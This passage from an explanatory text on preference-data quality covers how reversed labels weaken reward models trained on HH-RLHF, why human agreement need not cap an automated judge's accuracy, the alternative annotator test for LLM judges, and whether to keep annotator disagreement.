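Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped responses described earlier, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and reversed the labels on a random share of them. Wu then trained two models of different sizes on these pairs and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

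Reversing 16.3 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. The larger model's gap halved when 32.6 percent were reversed. Accuracy, the usual measure, fell much less. The table shows the smaller model's results.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
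| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A drop of 0.9 points would be easy to miss, even though the model ranked one pair in nine differently. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

A smaller score gap can leave the ranking of responses unchanged. Suppose people prefer one response to another 95 percent of the time. If a developer reverses 16.3 percent of the labels at random, the data will show people preferring it 80 percent of the time, and an accurate Bradley–Terry model should reduce the score gap from 2.9 to 1.4, with the same response still ahead. Halving every gap doesn't change which of several answers scores highest, but it does weaken training when the developer balances the reward against a penalty for changing the model too much.

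Wu therefore also tested the reward models by having each choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored the chosen answers. Choosing improved the answers less as more labels were reversed, and not at all when half were reversed. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores for its chosen answers rose as it had more answers to choose from. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, so rising scores are not evidence of better answers.

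The effect of labeling errors also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the narrowest score gaps or those with the widest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently when the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23 percent when the clear ones were. This is worrying because people are probably least reliable on close pairs.

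The result is also surprising, because in the Bradley–Terry loss a reversed label on a clear pair should change the scores more than one on a close pair, since it contradicts the model more strongly. Other researchers should repeat the test before developers use the result to decide where to spend their checking budget.

Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong before any were reversed. If so, 23 to 26 percent were wrong when the smaller model's score gap halved. Large errors can also go unnoticed outside experiments. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that nobody found until months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

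### Is human agreement a ceiling for automated judges?

Developers also use combined labels to grade automated judges. Researchers often claim that a judge cannot agree with people more often than people agree with one another. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made a version of this claim its main hypothesis. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in research papers, university lectures and textbook slides. They warn that relying on it can waste money, and describe a team that collected new labels after concluding that programs had reached the limit set by human agreement on older datasets.

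The claim is false when people make independent mistakes. Suppose two experts choose between two responses, and each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 71 percent of the time, as the judges in *GDPval* did under a somewhat different scoring rule, p is about 0.82.

A perfect judge would agree with one expert 82 percent of the time, because that is how often the expert is right, and with the majority of three such experts 92 percent of the time.

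Richie and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a simulation. Two noisy annotators labelled 1,000 training examples between them, and a simple model learned from their labels. On new examples, the annotators' labels matched each other with an F1 score of 0.58, while the model's labels matched theirs with an average score of 0.67. The model scored higher because it always gave the more likely label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one by chance. Its score could fall below the annotators' when the researchers withheld information from the model that the annotators had used.

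Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a limit on annotators' accuracy that also covers questions with more than two options. Two people who are both right must agree, so their average accuracy cannot exceed roughly the square root of their agreement rate, provided that one being right does not make the other less likely to be right. For 71 percent agreement, the limit is 84 percent. They argue that a model is better than the average annotator if it matches the combined human labels more often than this limit. This assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake.

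A model that has learned the annotators' biases may not meet that condition. Suppose the experts' shared preference for longer answers misleads them on 20 percent of pairs, and they otherwise behave as before. They would still agree with each other 71 percent of the time. A judge with the same bias and no random errors would match an expert 82 percent of the time. A judge that was always right would match an expert only 69 percent of the time, so it would appear much worse than the biased judge and slightly worse than another expert.

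*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) offers a related explanation for why models agreed with the labels more than people reading brain recordings usually agree with each other. One team had labelled the dataset, so a model could do well by learning that team's judgement.

The claimed ceiling can be real when neither response is better. If experts disagree only because they choose at random between responses too similar to tell apart, no judge can predict their choices, so 71 percent is also the most any judge can achieve. The same limit applies to average agreement with a panel that disagrees only because it is split equally between two standards. Letting experts declare a tie would help distinguish pairs that are too similar from those on which someone made a mistake.

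### The alternative annotator test

A developer may only need to know whether an automated judge can stand in for one more expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
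3. Calculate the judge's success rate, ρᶠ, and the annotator's, ρʰ.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is reliably above the annotator's after subtracting an allowance, ε, for the cost of hiring people:

$$\rho^f > \rho^h-\varepsilon$$

5. Repeat with each annotator set aside in turn, correcting for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Given enough items, a judge with a success rate of 70 percent could therefore pass against experts with rates of 85 percent. Passing means the judge is good enough for its price, which may be a poor standard when the items involve dangerous drug interactions.

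The allowance can determine whether a model passes. When the researchers varied it for four models on ten datasets, almost all the models passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost all failed with one below 0.05. With the suggested allowances, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the ten datasets, though sometimes only after the researchers added examples to the prompt or changed it in other ways. Those models are now well out of date, so the results matter less than the method.

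The test rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between fixed options, the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer. On the oncologists' pair, a judge that chose response 1 would beat the third oncologist and tie with the other two. A judge that noticed the interaction and correctly chose response 2 would only tie with all three.

The researchers acknowledge that weak annotators can also make the test too easy. They advise publishing how much the annotators agree and using a smaller allowance when agreement is low. When a task has only one trusted expert, they suggest checking whether the judge matches that expert better than non-experts do.

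### Judges do better where people agree

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people judge a chatbot's continuation from each of several thousand points in conversations by professional scriptwriters, then measured how often automated judges gave the most common human label.

| Human agreement | Judge answering yes or no | Judge using a five-point scale |
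|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. However, even a perfect judge would seem to do worse on items that split the annotators, because more of the majority labels on those items are wrong, and this accounts for part of the pattern. If five people each independently get a two-way question right 70 percent of the time, their unanimous answers are right 99 percent of the time, but their three-to-two majorities only 70 percent.

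A developer who tests a judge only on unanimous items will therefore get a high score that doesn't apply to disputed ones. Whether the judge agrees with the majority on disputed items is weak evidence of its quality. A better test would compare its answers with the reasons each side gave, or with a verifiable fact.

### Keeping disagreement or forcing one answer

Kraus and Kroll recommend treating disagreement between annotators according to the type of task. This resembles the earlier distinction between checkable questions and matters of taste or value. They would remove disagreement about how often a name appears in a document, expect some disagreement about ambiguous images even with good guidelines, and keep disagreement about what counts as sexist language so that it can be studied. They also reject the view that every label is equally valid, since people make mistakes in subjective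 tasks too. They support their case mainly with argument and an example of choosing between two safety classifiers, and they don't show that a model trained on the full spread of labels gives better answers.

Developers can reply that a deployed model must still produce one response. When a patient asks about a treatment, the model can't divide its answer in proportion to the experts' votes. A single label also takes less space to store and is easier to train on and to use as a test key.

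Even if a model must give a single response, its developer can keep all the experts' labels when deciding what that response should be. Suppose 60 percent of experts give response X a score of 5 and 40 percent give it 1, while everyone gives response Y a score of 3.3. X has the higher average, 3.4, but many experts consider it terrible. A developer who kept only the majority's preference would choose X without knowing there was a reason to consider Y. With the full scores, the developer could choose Y for a health service and X for an app whose users can easily ask for another answer. The developer could also train the model to ask what the user wants before replying.

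A developer that keeps disagreement in its data must pay several experts for each item and may preserve their mistakes along with their opinions. It can preserve fewer mistakes by settling the facts before counting preferences. For the oncologists' pair, it would correct the drug recommendation in response 1 and ask all three to compare the responses again. If the third oncologist then preferred response 1, the original split was about safety, but if she still preferred response 2, the developer would have a real difference of opinion to record.
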